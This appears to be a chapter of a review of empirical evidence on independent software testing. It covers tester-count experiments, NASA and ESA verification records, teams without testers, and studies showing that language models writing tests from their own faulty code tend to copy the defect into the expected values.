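*More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) directly studied the number of testers. In the experiment, 130 students tested jEdit, a text editor, by hand. In the first year, 79 students had two hours each. In the second year, 51 students had no time limit and spent 9.87 hours on average. The researchers had planted 24 defects in the features that both groups tested, and the program also had real defects.

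| Testers | Total hours | Different defects found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One with a two-hour limit | 2 | 7.58 |
| Two with a two-hour limit | 4 | 12.07 |
| Three with a two-hour limit | 6 | 15.11 |
| Five with a two-hour limit | 10 | 19.32 |
| One without a limit | 9.87 | 11.28 |
| Two without a limit | 19.74 | 16.98 |

Individually, the hurried student testers found fewer defects than the unhurried ones but worked much faster. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review that recomputed the statistics from the raw data, confirms that both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Together, five hurried testers found 71% more defects than one unhurried tester in about the same total time. Two hurried testers found slightly more than the unhurried one in less than half the time.

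Mäntylä and Itkonen simulated the groups of testers by combining individual students' results at random 10,000 times and counting the different defects in each combination. No group had to meet, divide up the work or sort its reports. Five testers with 7.58 defects each would have made about 38 valid reports between them, roughly half of them duplicates that someone would have to recognise. Invalid reports also accumulate, so a larger share of a big group's findings is wrong.

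The two conditions also came from different years, without random assignment. The hurried students worked in a classroom with staff present, while the unhurried students worked unsupervised and reported their own hours. On the other hand, the unhurried students were twice as likely to have worked as testers, which should have helped them. A gap of 71% is probably too large for these differences to explain, though the exact figure could easily differ elsewhere.

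Mäntylä and Itkonen connect their result with positive test bias. A single tester tends to stay with her first idea of how the program might fail, and more hours don't necessarily give her a new one. Five testers may start from five different ideas, so as a group they will check more of the ways the program could fail, even if they are all equally biased.

The 71% measures the value of spreading the same hours over more people. None of these results show the effect of independence from the author, because nobody in the experiment had written jEdit, and the lone tester was just as independent of its developers as the five were. A programmer who brings in a colleague gets both an outsider and a second person looking for errors, so an experiment has to separate these two effects before it can attribute any improvement to the colleague's independence.

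In an older experiment by Wood and colleagues, which Mäntylä and Itkonen reanalyse, one tester found 56.5% of the defects on average. Two testers found 72.1% between them when they used the same technique and 74.8% when they used different ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a second person, while changing the technique added only 2.7 percentage points. The testers' misses also overlapped, as expected from the models in the previous section. If the misses had been independent, two testers would have found about 81% of the defects, but the average for all pairs was 73.0%.

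Splitting a fixed number of hours between two readers does not always find more defects. In inspection data from Biffl and Halling, which the same paper discusses, one person who read a document for four hours found 18% of its defects, while two people who read for two hours each found 16%. With six hours in total, splitting the time did slightly better. A reader needs some time with a long document before finding anything, and two readers each have to spend that time.

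The same problem affects the comparisons of whole teams. If the testing teams in Sunyaev and Basten's experiment added five people's work to each project, larger original teams would probably have achieved some of the improvement. The same doubt applies to the independent team at Virginia Tech. A fairer test would give the self-testing teams as many extra hours for testing as the other teams get from outsiders. It would also need many more than three teams per side. Recruiting that many is expensive, which may be why the question has stayed open for so long.

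## Records from spaceflight and other safety-critical projects

Space agencies have paid professional teams to check large programs for years at a time, which no university experiment could afford. The records of that work come from experienced engineers and include defects that could have destroyed a spacecraft, but most don't include a comparable project without an independent team. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which measured how contractors built software for the Goddard Space Flight Center, did compare projects with and without an independent team, and the results were unfavorable to the independent team.

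### Four satellite projects at Goddard

The laboratory compared four programs that supported satellite operations from the ground. Two projects began in 1978 without independent checking, and two began in October 1979 with it. In *Methodology Evaluation*, a 1981 NASA workshop talk, Page gave the figures behind the negative conclusion in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*.

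The checkers worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, as did the developers and Page, but in a different part of the company. The team averaged 1.1 full-time equivalent staff, with a peak of three, and its work came to 16 to 18% of the development effort. The checkers reviewed the requirements and the design, ran their own system tests, and compared the finished product with the requirements. They reported everything they found but left the fixes to others.

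Page judged the experiment by seven measures and stated the result he hoped for on each. Several of the measures refer to acceptance testing, in which the customer tests the finished software before putting it into use.

| Measure | Hoped for | Without the team | With the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all errors recorded during development | 50% lower | Baseline | 84 to 90% lower |
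| Complex design errors, as a share of design errors | 50% lower | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Errors found after acceptance testing began, as a share of all errors | 50% lower | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Cost of correcting one of those late errors (average error = 1) | 20 to 25% lower | 2.78 and 2.76 | 2.88 and 2.76 |
| System and acceptance testing, as a share of development cost | Below the usual 29% | Higher than with the team | 26.6% and 31.1% |
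| Errors in operation per 1,000 lines | Below the usual 0.5 to 0.6 | No worse than with the team | Above the usual rate |
| Developers' staff-months per 1,000 lines | The usual 1.7 or less | Cheaper than with the team | 2.2 |

The laboratory recorded errors only from the start of coding, so the data omit anything the checkers caught during design. Requirements errors fell sharply as a share of the errors recorded, as one would expect if the checkers had cleared up most of them before coding began. Page also reported very few late surprises about what the software was supposed to do. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of error became more common. One project with a team had 10.6 errors per 1,000 lines before acceptance testing, against 7.9 in one without, but a difference of that size would lower the share by only about a quarter.

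More surprisingly, the share of complex design errors did not fall. Page had expected such a small team to miss simple mistakes buried in the detail of a design but to catch complex ones, which involve several components and get more attention in design reviews.

The modest improvement in late errors was entirely in those found during acceptance testing. The share of errors found in operation was 5.0 and 6.9% with the team and 3.4 and 5.3% without it. Either the checkers found some errors earlier without reducing the number left for users, or the two later programs were worse to begin with. Four projects by different people are not enough to tell which. If the later programs were harder to write, these figures may understate how much the team helped.

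Together, the two projects with a team of independent checkers took about 85% more effort than the two earlier ones for the same amount of code. Development alone took 2.2 staff-months per 1,000 lines, about 30% more than usual, and the checkers' own work brought the total to about 2.6, roughly 50% more than usual. The 85% figure probably exaggerates the effort added by independent checking, because the two earlier projects must have taken unusually little, about 1.4 staff-months per 1,000 lines. Page had expected dealing with the checkers to slow the developers by 10%, but they slowed by about 30%, partly because of other problems that he did not specify.

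Page blamed inexperience for some of the result. In his experience, people make many mistakes the first time they try a method, overcompensate the second time, and settle on what suits them the third time. He also described developers who were already at odds with the people who wrote the requirements, the people who ran the acceptance tests, the computer operators and the customer. The checkers became another adversary, and the manager responsible for both teams had to deal with twice as many complaints.

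Page still thought an independent team would pay for itself on ground software projects of about 10 to 12 staff-years or more. For software that flies on the spacecraft, which has to be more reliable, he put the threshold at 5 or 6. Most of the laboratory's projects took between 4 and 12 staff-years. These thresholds were his judgement, and the four projects did not test them.

### Eleven years of Shuttle reports

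NASA assigned an independent team to check the Space Shuttle's flight software in 1988, after inquiries into the Challenger disaster criticised the lack of independent oversight. The team belonged to a separate company with its own budget and its own reporting line to NASA. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) analyses the 777 issue reports the team had filed by mid-1999.

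An issue report records a question about the software or its documents, and there may be nothing wrong with either. The team graded each report from severity 1, for problems that could cause an explosion or loss of control, to severity 5, for matters such as programming style. Four in five reports were graded 4 or 5, including those about typing errors in documents. Zelkowitz and Rus concentrated on the other 164.

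Of these, 64 led to no change, usually because the software was right and its description was incomplete. Another 20 asked the developer to run or explain a test. The remaining 80 led to proposed changes, and 13 of those concerned possible defects that could have endangered a mission. The team raised 47 of the 80 while the developer was still working on the requirements and the code. It raised the other 33, including five of severity 1, after the developer had released the software to NASA. NASA could then spend another year testing it before a flight.

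Over ten releases, the developer recorded 1,095 defects in the main flight software, while the independent team filed 51 reports of severity 1 to 3 that Zelkowitz and Rus could tie to one of those releases. The developer had its own separate group of checkers, so the outside team was looking for defects that group had missed. The outside team's share was larger late in the process, when it filed 27 reports and the developer recorded 209 defects, than early on, when it filed 24 and the developer recorded 886. These ratios are rough, because a report is not always a defect and some of the reports concerned the Shuttle's backup software.

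Software released before the team started in 1988 contained 14 known errors of severity 1, nine of which were present on flights. Software released afterwards contained three. Only one of those was present on a flight, and it was in code that never ran. But the early releases were written when the software was new, whereas a typical later release changed only about a tenth of it. There had also been more years to find errors in the old releases. Zelkowitz and Rus are sure that independent checking improved the detection of defects, but they accept that other improvements in development may have contributed too.

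In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) studied a smaller Shuttle system, which updated flight data on the day of launch. They broke 100 of the independent team's reports down into 695 errors and noted when the team had found each one. The team found 41% before coding began, 57% during coding and unit testing, and 3% in later testing.

How early the checkers found errors depended heavily on which documents they had. The team found 88% of 170 errors before coding in the five components that had the usual requirements and design documents, but only 25% of 525 errors in the four that lacked some of these documents. To catch a misunderstanding before it reaches the code, an outside checker evidently needs a written statement of what the code should do.

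Neal and colleagues concluded that independent checking had reduced costs and left fewer hidden errors. Their data support neither claim well. They did not grade the errors by severity, and they had no figures for what corrections cost and no data from after the system entered service. They took the small number of errors found in later testing as a sign that few remained, but they counted only the errors the independent team found, and the developer may have found many more during that testing. The manager of the checking team had written many of the reports and decided which phase each one belonged to.

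### From a finding to a decision

A finding improves the software only if somebody acts on it. In *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, Easterbrook (1996) used a case from the Space Station to trace what happens to findings on NASA projects.

The checkers examined the rules that the station's computers follow to recover from errors on a communications line. The developer had written these rules as long English sentences full of "and" and "or", which the checkers could not interpret with confidence. The checkers rewrote the rules as a table, turned the table into a formal model, and used a software tool to look for contradictions. They found that the rules required more than one recovery action under several combinations of conditions. This happened because nobody had written down the assumption that the software had to carry out its tests in the order in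 which the document listed them.

By then the developer was rewriting that part of the requirements, so the checkers stopped and waited for the new version. This difficulty is common because checkers need a draft early enough for changes to be easy to make, but an early draft may be out of date before they finish analysing it. In a scenario Easterbrook worked through, three months pass between a checker's report and the next draft, and a later edit by somebody else can bring the same error back.

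Disputes take longer to resolve. If the developer rejects a finding, the checkers' manager can take it to the developer's manager, then to the NASA board that controls changes, and then to higher committees. Each step can add several months. The checkers usually have to explain a technical risk to senior managers with little experience of software, who can more easily follow the developer's objection that the correction will cost money. Managerial independence lets the checkers appeal to people above the developer, but it doesn't let them decide the outcome. Easterbrook concluded that they need an ally inside the customer's organisation.

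Even accepted findings could take years to close. The serious Shuttle reports that NASA closed by 1999 had been open for an average of 284 days, and one had been open for 3,049 days. Much of this delay was deliberate, because any edit might introduce a new error. NASA left harmless faults alone until it had another reason to change the same module.

Easterbrook also described two benefits that a count of reports would not include. Checkers and developers settle many minor errors by telephone without filing a report. Developers who expect an outside review also have a reason to improve their own checks, to find errors before the checkers do.

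### European reviews of tests

Under the European Space Agency (ESA) *Independent Software Verification and Validation Handbook*, another organisation checks both the specifications and the code. Silva and Lopes's *Independent Test Verification* reported on a less common practice, in which outsiders check the tests. ESA's process allowed development teams to do their own validation, so its guide called for an independent review of the result.

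Silva and Lopes worked for Critical Software, a Portuguese company that carries out such reviews. They pooled its results from 11 aerospace systems with a total of about 660,000 lines of code. All the developers had more than ten years' experience of safety-critical work and had already written the tests. The reviewers went through 1,403 test procedures in about 2,300 hours and raised 535 issues. They rated 117 as major, meaning that important information was missing or the problem threatened the system. They rated 378 as minor, and the other 40 were only comments. More than three quarters of the issues were accepted.

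That works out at one major issue for every 20 hours of work, although the systems varied a great deal. One very large system accounted for 333 of the 535 issues, while another produced only two, both minor. All 11 systems had some requirements that no test covered and others that the tests covered only in part. In the web shop, such a gap would be a missing test for an order of exactly €100. A missing test is not a defect in the program, and the code may well be right. Silva and Lopes could not say how often it was wrong, because their customers did not allow them to publish concrete problems.

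The same restriction limits a larger collection. *Overview of 10 Years of ISVV Findings in Safety-Critical Systems* (Silva and Lopes, 2012) covers more than 3,000 issues from independent aerospace reviews on three continents, with the technical details removed. *An Empirical Approach to Improve the Quality and Dependability of Critical Systems* (Silva, 2017) classifies 1,070 defects from independent reviews by type, effect and cause. These reviews took place after the developers' regular checks, and Silva took the number of defects that remained as a reason to question how well those checks worked.

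### How many would have escaped?

These counts don't show how many defects would have reached users without the independent team. When the team reports an error in a requirements document, the developer corrects it, and nobody learns whether a programmer would have noticed it later. To find out, a project could withhold the team's reports until the developers had finished their own testing, then compare the two sets of findings. But the developers would meanwhile be building on known errors, which a space agency has good reasons not to allow.

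Later checks would probably have caught many of the errors that an outside team finds during the requirements phase, though at a higher cost. The five severity 1 defects that the Shuttle team reported after release are stronger evidence that outside testing finds errors that would otherwise be missed, since the developer had already finished its own tests. NASA's further testing might still have caught some of them before launch.

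Counts also depend on what people choose to write down. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) gives an extreme example from outside spaceflight. Analysts checked part of a mature, widely used industrial automation system with a tool that searches code for likely errors. The tool produced 2,462 findings, which manual review reduced to eight significant ones. One of the defects was a timing fault that would occur about once in 20 years on a single device, but about once every four months at a site with 60 of them. The same analysis could be reported as thousands of findings or as eight, depending on the stage of the review, and a defect's severity may depend on how many of the devices are in use.

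NASA's recent publications don't fill the gap. *Economic Output, Education, and More* reports that NASA's independent verification programme closed 26 high-priority risks, 21 of them directly related to software assurance, affecting 15 projects in the 2022 financial year. These figures count potential problems rather than defects, and don't show the stage at which each problem was noticed. In a later review, NASA (2026) used generative AI to collect the software hazards recorded for its Orion, Space Launch System and other programmes, and grouped them into ten recurring types. One type covers defects in requirements, design and code, and another covers the failure of several backup units that run identical software. The review recommends more independent checking where hazards are concentrated, but does not report how many defects such checking has found.

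Comparing reviewed projects with unreviewed ones would not solve the problem either, because agencies do not choose which projects to review at random. They pay for independent checking where a failure would be catastrophic, and those projects also tend to have experienced developers, strict processes and more testing of every kind. If the software rarely fails, any of these could be the reason. But critical software is often complicated, so a reviewed project may have more defects than an ordinary one even if the review works well.

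The same selection happens within a project. Zelkowitz and Rus, in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, explained that the budget never covered all of the Shuttle's software. The team started with 15 functions in 1988 and kept only six of them from 1992, mainly those used during ascent and descent. It used a scoring tool to decide how closely to examine each one. Its rate of findings therefore can't be extended to the rest of the Shuttle's code, and even less to ordinary commercial software such as a web shop.

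### Misread and missing requirements

Despite these problems, the records all show that independent teams were good at finding requirements that were ambiguous, missing or misunderstood. At Goddard, this was the only one of the seven measures that clearly improved. Zelkowitz and Rus attributed the discovery of many of the Shuttle's requirements problems to the checkers' precise reading of the documents. The main issue in the Space Station case was an unstated assumption, and in every system the European reviewers found requirements without adequate tests. Much of the independent team's benefit in the Virginia Tech study also came from questioning ambiguous statements. As in the discount example, developers who have misread a requirement are unlikely to notice their mistake by running the program.

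However, some of the pattern reflects what the teams were hired to do. The Shuttle team spent most of its time reviewing requirements, code and other people's test results, and seldom ran the software, so it would be expected to find mostly problems in documents. About a third of all the Shuttle reports concerned mismatches between the software and its documentation. The Goddard team is better evidence because it also checked the design and ran its own system tests. It still made a clear difference only in requirements, though that result rests on two projects and a very small team. Neal and colleagues' data point the other way, since more than half of the errors were found during coding, although mostly in components whose documents were incomplete.

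If the main gain from independent testing is in requirements, a second person who checks AI-written code only against the prompt will miss most of that gain.

### What independent checking costs

Advocates of independent checking argue that it saves more effort than it takes, because errors take more effort to correct the longer they remain. The Goddard data support the premise. On all four projects, correcting an error found in operation took between 7 and 11 times as much effort as correcting one found during coding.

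The saving was still too small to cover the cost of the team. Page estimated that these projects spent about 15% of their budget on correcting errors during system and acceptance testing. Correcting all of those errors during coding instead would have halved that cost, saving 7.5%, but the team cost 16 to 18%. The rest of the saving would have had to come from maintenance, which cost only about 15% as much as development because the satellites lasted only one to three years. Page noted that for software that stays in use longer, maintenance usually costs 30 to 100% as much as development, which leaves much more to save.

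Other studies report better returns. Zelkowitz and Rus could not quantify the savings from the Shuttle team, but they cited earlier work that found a return of between 1.3 and 1.8 on similar NASA software. Easterbrook knew of studies that had counted the problems independent teams found and estimated what it would have cost to find them later. These studies appeared to show that the teams paid for themselves several times over, but he thought their methods had serious difficulties. Such an estimate also depends on knowing when somebody else would have found each problem, which the records do not show.

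Saving money on corrections was never the main reason to fund the Shuttle's independent team. In the late 1990s the team cost between $3 million and $3.5 million a year, about 3% of the budget for developing and checking the software. Easterbrook put the cost of one mission at around $700 million and of a replacement shuttle at $2 billion. At his figure of $3.2 million a year, the team would break even on the hardware alone if it lowered the yearly chance of losing a shuttle to a software fault by one in 625. No one can confirm from the records that it did. But the team reported 13 possible defects serious enough to endanger a mission in about eleven years, so it may well have lowered the risk that much, even if other checks would have caught most of those defects.

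## Commercial teams that work without separate testers

The best evidence that a team can manage without separate testers comes from work such as running a website, where a company can release a small change, see how it behaves and correct it the same day. NASA could not test Shuttle software this way, because it could not launch a Shuttle just to find out whether the software worked.

### Three web portal teams

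In *Quality Experience* (2016), Prechelt, Schmeisky and Zieris interviewed and observed three agile teams, which deliver software in short cycles and adjust their plans as they go. Each team had long-term responsibility for part of a web portal for online business. One had separate testers and two did not.

In the two teams without testers, the developers felt responsible for how their software worked in use. Automated tests helped them release changes often, and they soon saw how each change worked for users. Prechelt and colleagues concluded that in this kind of business, handing software to testers seemed to disrupt user feedback more than it improved quality. One plausible reason is that a developer who waits a week for a test report has started on something else by the time it arrives, and no user has tried the change yet.

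The researchers attached two conditions. The software has to be modular, meaning that developers can change its parts largely separately, and the domain has to be suitable. According to *Prerequisites for Teams Without Testers*, a practitioner's essay, developers can work out the effects of a change fairly easily when the system's parts connect at few points. The teams in that essay could also release at any time, and they monitored the live system. Even so, they did not accept major bugs just because they could fix them quickly.

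Two teams are enough to show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does. The study aimed to explain successful teams, so it doesn't measure how many others dropped their testers and regretted it.

### What users notice

Users are in some ways ideal second checkers because they share almost nothing with the author of the code. They also don't work from the specification, so they can expose mistakes in it.

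Customers report an error sooner when there are more of them. Suppose the web shop takes 1,000 orders a day, one order in 200 comes to exactly €100, and one overcharged customer in 20 complains. Five customers a day lose their discount, so the first complaint arrives after about four days, when the shop has overcharged about 20 people by €200 in total. At a shop with ten orders a day, the first complaint would take more than a year. More frequent releases would not shorten the wait, because a customer still has to notice the error.

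Customers also report some failures much more readily than others. If the programmer had made the opposite mistake and given the discount on orders of €95, hardly anyone would have complained. Monitoring might catch this, but only if somebody had read the rule correctly and already decided what the shop's discounts should look like.

The domain matters because the shop can refund €200 to the 20 overcharged customers and apologise, but the maker of an infusion pump can't wait for patients to report a wrong dose.

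### A project that added testers

Dóra, Oliveira and Moura (2013), in *Improving Quality in Agile Development Processes*, describe a change in the opposite direction. A university laboratory in Brazil added a separate quality group, with its own manager, after three releases of a backup system that ran across a network of users' computers. The team was not commercial, and most of its developers were students.

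| Release | Separate testers | Code covered by automated tests | Manual tests | Median life of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0% | 0 | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 21% | 74 | 19 days |
| 3 | No | 18% | 160 | 221 days |
| 4 | Yes | 34% | 275 | 60 days |
| 5 | Yes | 62% | 229 | 13 days |
| 6 | Yes | 91% | 143 | 5 days |

From the third release to the sixth, coverage rose from 18% to 91% and the median life of a defect fell from 221 days to 5. Neither figure measures how many defects the testers caught. Under the new process, the team stopped testing when coverage reached a set target, and Dóra and colleagues cite a survey that favoured a target of more than 90%. The 91% mainly shows that the team met its target. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the expected values are right, so the shop programmer's three tests can run all of her discount code and pass even though the price is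 wrong.

The life of a defect measures how quickly the team fixed the problems it knew about. Using the third release as the point of comparison also makes the result look better, since the median in the second was only 19 days. The data for the fourth release contain an error, because they give a median of 60 days and a mean of 24. If half the defects lasted at least 60 days, the mean can't be below 30.

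More relevantly, Dóra and colleagues report that the new process, unlike the old one, met a benchmark under which users and others find only 1 to 5% of defects after release. They do not give the underlying percentages.

Other practices changed along with the testers. The quality group checked each sentence of the requirements for gaps and ambiguities. The laboratory halved the usual length of a programming task. Developers added "contracts", conditions that the code's inputs and outputs must satisfy. New code had to pass automated tests before it joined the shared version, and the full set of tests ran every night. Dóra and colleagues give some of the credit to the testers' independence, partly because the testers did not feel guilty about revealing defects they had not created. But they accept that they could not separate the effects of these changes.

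Their experience is compatible with that of the web portal teams. Users give slow feedback on a backup system, because they may discover a fault only when they lose a file and try to restore it. The program also had to work with many operating systems, firewalls and antivirus programs, more than a developer would normally have on her own computer.

### Defects found by people with other jobs

A company without testers may still have many people besides the code's author looking for defects. Defect records from 2008 at three medium-sized companies that sold software to engineers show how widely this work can be shared. One company had a test group, one had no testers, and one had no testers on staff but hired two test consultants for a few months.

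Where there was a test group, project engineers and similar staff reported almost as many defects as the testers. At the company without testers, customers reported the most, followed by developers. Both companies without a test group had chosen not to have one because they thought knowing the product and the customers' work mattered more than testing skill.

Sales staff and consultants found many defects when they prepared demonstrations and tried new features as a customer would, often too late to fix them before the release. One company got good results by having an internal customer demonstrate the software to its developers after each development cycle, which made it harder for the developers to hide problems.

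The companies were less likely to fix defects reported by testers than those reported by developers. The company with a test group had fixed 58% of the defects its testers reported and 78% of those its developers reported. At the company with consultants, the figures were 36% for the consultants and 57% for the developers, and many of the consultants' reports were still open about eight months after the consultants had left. Managers said that specialised testers can report many defects that don't always matter much to users. The fix rates may also differ because some developers used the database as their own task list and because, as one manager pointed out, developers often know how to fix a defect by the time they report it.

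The records also omit defects that developers fixed as soon as they found them, and the companies did not track how many hours each group spent on testing. The records show that people with other jobs find many defects, but not that they do so more efficiently than testers would.

At the company without testers, the developers who built a feature also wrote its test cases, and someone else ran them. That person still checked the results against the developers' expected values. A colleague running the shop programmer's tests would confirm that an order of €100 costs €100, unless she knew the rule. The company tried to have as many of the tests as possible run by people who dealt with customers, who were the most likely to know such a rule.

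### Test roles before AI

During the 2010s some organisations also began to rethink their existing test roles. The Guardian's software department kept the testers' job but redefined it, explaining in *The software testing identity crisis* (2015) that its quality team would concentrate on quality as a whole instead of just on testing.

InfoQ (2015), a news site for software developers, reported a more radical view from a practitioner named Prins, who doubted that teams needed more specialised testers when so many checks ran automatically and each release changed so little. Users supplied the scenarios and developers turned them into test scripts, so the people who knew what the software should do still influenced the expected results, even as the separate acceptance test came into question.

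Prins also said that test coverage had increased, but coverage is as weak a measure here as it was in Brazil. To find out whether such a change had worked, a company would need to compare how many defects reached its users before and after, allowing for any change in how often it released software and how closely it monitored failures.

Shore (2019), in *Agile Without Dedicated QA*, mentions stories of early teams that used Extreme Programming, an agile method, and produced a tenth of the usual number of defects. These teams often had no dedicated testers. They often had no bug-tracking system either, so it is hard to know how they counted defects.

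Nordmann's *Don't Do Quality Assurance* reports that client teams with dedicated testers often shipped more bugs, and argues that developers relax when finding problems is someone else's job. The cause could also run the other way, since a team with many bugs has more reason to hire a tester. Easterbrook, by contrast, thought the prospect of outside review gave NASA's developers a reason to be more careful. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on how much trouble it causes developers when someone else finds a problem in their work.

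Testers who kept their jobs may have lost some of their authority. *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing* (2026) assumes that once a separate test phase disappears, testers influence decisions mainly through their relationships with colleagues. If so, a team can keep its testers but lose most of the managerial independence that IEEE describes.

### How teams come to their testing habits

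In Prechelt and colleagues' account, the arrangement depends on developers' sense of responsibility, which a manager can't simply order them to feel. In *On the emergence of testing strategies*, Swillus, Hoda and Zaidman (2026) interviewed 19 software developers about why they do or don't test. They concluded that a team's testing habits develop gradually, without anyone really planning them.

Existing tests give developers examples to copy and adapt, and show newcomers what the team expects. Conversations during code reviews, or after a major failure, can persuade people to test more. The same process can also discourage testing, as when a team comes to regard part of its software as untestable and stops trying to test it.

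Responsibility for quality motivated some of the developers and burdened others. When an organisation demanded a certain level of coverage, developers who saw no value in it sometimes wrote useless tests to comply. The interviews by Swillus and colleagues suggest that a company which removes its testers and sets a coverage target may meet the target without its developers taking the care that made the web portal teams successful, though the study did not measure which habits catch more defects.

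### When an agent writes the code

The web portal teams worked before coding agents existed. A modular design and a suitable domain depend mostly on the project, so using an agent need not change either. Agents also make automated tests easier to write, although tests written in the same session as the code can repeat its mistakes. Meeting a coverage target is even weaker evidence of good testing when an agent can produce tests on demand.

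The author's knowledge of the code is harder to preserve. When a customer complains about a price, a programmer who wrote the discount condition last week will probably know where to look. If she only skimmed the agent's version before approving it, she knows much less about the code. An agent can reread the code quickly and may well find the fault once somebody describes the failure. But the reason for using "greater than" in an earlier session won't be available in a new one unless someone recorded it.

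Users still give feedback, but it may arrive too late to be easy to use. If an agent makes ten changes a day, about 40 more will be live by the time the shop's first complaint arrives on the fourth day. Prins's argument for less testing relied on small releases, so a team using an agent would have to keep its releases small and be able to tell which change caused a failure. Somebody also has to give the agent information about what happens after release, because an agent that stops when its tests pass will not receive the customer's complaint by itself.

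The programmer may still feel responsible for the result, particularly if she has to answer the customer. That helps more if she has time to understand what she approves. A busy shop that releases changes one at a time and reads its complaints every day could find a boundary error within a week, even if nobody on the team remembers the code. The developers of a payroll program that runs once a month would have far fewer chances to find a similar mistake.

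## Experiments in which one AI model writes the code and the tests

The payroll program's developers depend more on their tests than the web shop's developers do, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests can copy a defect from one into the other. Since 2024, several research groups have measured how often this happens and how much writing the tests in a fresh session helps.

### How a defect gets into its own test

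*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a defect in Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. One of the library's functions should return "true" whenever two text objects contain the same text, even if the objects are of different types. The faulty version returned "false" when it compared "abc" in one type with "abc" in another. Zhao and colleagues gave this code to a model and asked for tests, and one of the tests made the same comparison and expected "false".

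The model chose an input that could reveal the defect, which most comparisons could not. But it took the expected value from the faulty code, so the test passes.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for this effect in the probabilities that models assign to text. When the prompt contained the faulty code rather than the corrected code, DeepSeek-V3 gave each token (a word or part of a word) in tests that copied a defect about 10% more probability, on average. At that rate, a 50-token test becomes nearly 150 times as probable. Tests that exposed a defect became less probable with the faulty code in the prompt.

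### Tests from the coding session and from a fresh one

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how many faults go undetected as a result, using five models and three public collections of Python tasks. HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP (974) contain mostly short exercises, while the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench also require software libraries. Each task comes with a description, a correct reference program and reference tests.

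Each model wrote ten programs per task from the description. The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing but returned wrong answers. They also dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, because its fault would be too easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The model then wrote tests in two ways. In the first, it continued the coding session, which already contained the task description and the faulty program. To compare both methods on the same faults, the researchers inserted the selected program as the model's own earlier answer. In the second, the model started a fresh session with only the task description. It could revise its tests to fix compilation errors, but not to make them pass.

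A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program. Tests from the coding session detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from a fresh session detected 25%. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. The table shows how many percentage points lower the detection rate was when the model could see the code than when it wrote tests from the description alone.

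| Model | Coding session | Fresh session with description and code | Code, with step-by-step reasoning | Code, with self-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Mean of the five | 12.7 | 13.2 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

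Konstantinou and colleagues describe the gains from a fresh session as relative to the coding session, but the figures must be percentage points. A relative gain of 11.7%, the average they report, would raise the fault detection rate from 14% to less than 16%, not to 25%. In relative terms, the fresh sessions detected nearly 80% more faults than the coding sessions.

The reported average of 11.7 also doesn't match the mean of the five models, which is 12.7. Weighting probably doesn't explain the difference, since three of the paper's other averages match plain means. The average for step-by-step reasoning is also one point below the mean, at 13.4 instead of 14.4. In each case, either the average or at least one model's figure is wrong. The error is too small to affect the conclusion.

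When a fresh session contained the code as well as the description, the detection rate was about as low as in the coding session. Once the model had the code, adding the description improved detection by only 1.9 points on average. Of the five things that an author and a checker can share, this experiment mainly isolates the effect of seeing the code, because the same model worked from the same description with and without the code. An agent that starts a fresh session by opening the file it has to test would probably lose most of the benefit of the fresh session.

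Better prompting did not close the gap either. Step-by-step reasoning has the model work out the expected behaviour before it writes any tests. Self-questioning has it write tests, answer questions designed to expose mistakes in them, and then revise them. A third technique, in which the model first summarises the code in words, did worst, at 15.5 points below the description alone.

The number of tests doesn't explain the difference. Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests with self-questioning and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. GPT-5-mini wrote the fewest tests when it worked from the description, but still detected more faults that way. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain the difference either. It was between 95% and 99% for every model in both the coding session and the fresh session.

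These detection rates apply to faults that the researchers selected for being hard to find. Of 100 such faults, about 86 would get past tests from the coding session and about 75 would get past tests from a fresh one, so a fresh session is better but still a weak check. The tasks were also short, and most of the models were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. Because the experiment included only faulty programs, it doesn't show how often tests from a fresh session would reject correct code, which was a serious problem in *Built on Broken Assumptions*.

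### Triggering a fault without detecting it

A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if its expected value is also right. The web shop's test for an order of exactly €100 triggers the fault but does not detect it, because its expected value is €100 instead of €90.

In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. A model that can see the code may more easily choose inputs that reach the fault, but it then tends to record the wrong answer as the expected value. This suggests that the fresh session's advantage comes from better expected values, although the researchers did not directly measure whether those values were correct.

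The difference between triggering and detection was even larger in a related study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors also worked on the first experiment, and it used the same five models, so it is not an independent confirmation. The models wrote 233,300 programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. The researchers kept 6,066 hard faults, each triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. They then built test suites that reached as much coverage as the available tests allowed. These suites triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1 to 2% of them.

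Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that triggered a fault and asked the model for new expected values, showing it the task description but not the code. This raised detection by about 6.6 points on average and by 27 points at most. The improvement is small, considering that the model was given the right inputs, which nobody would know in real work.

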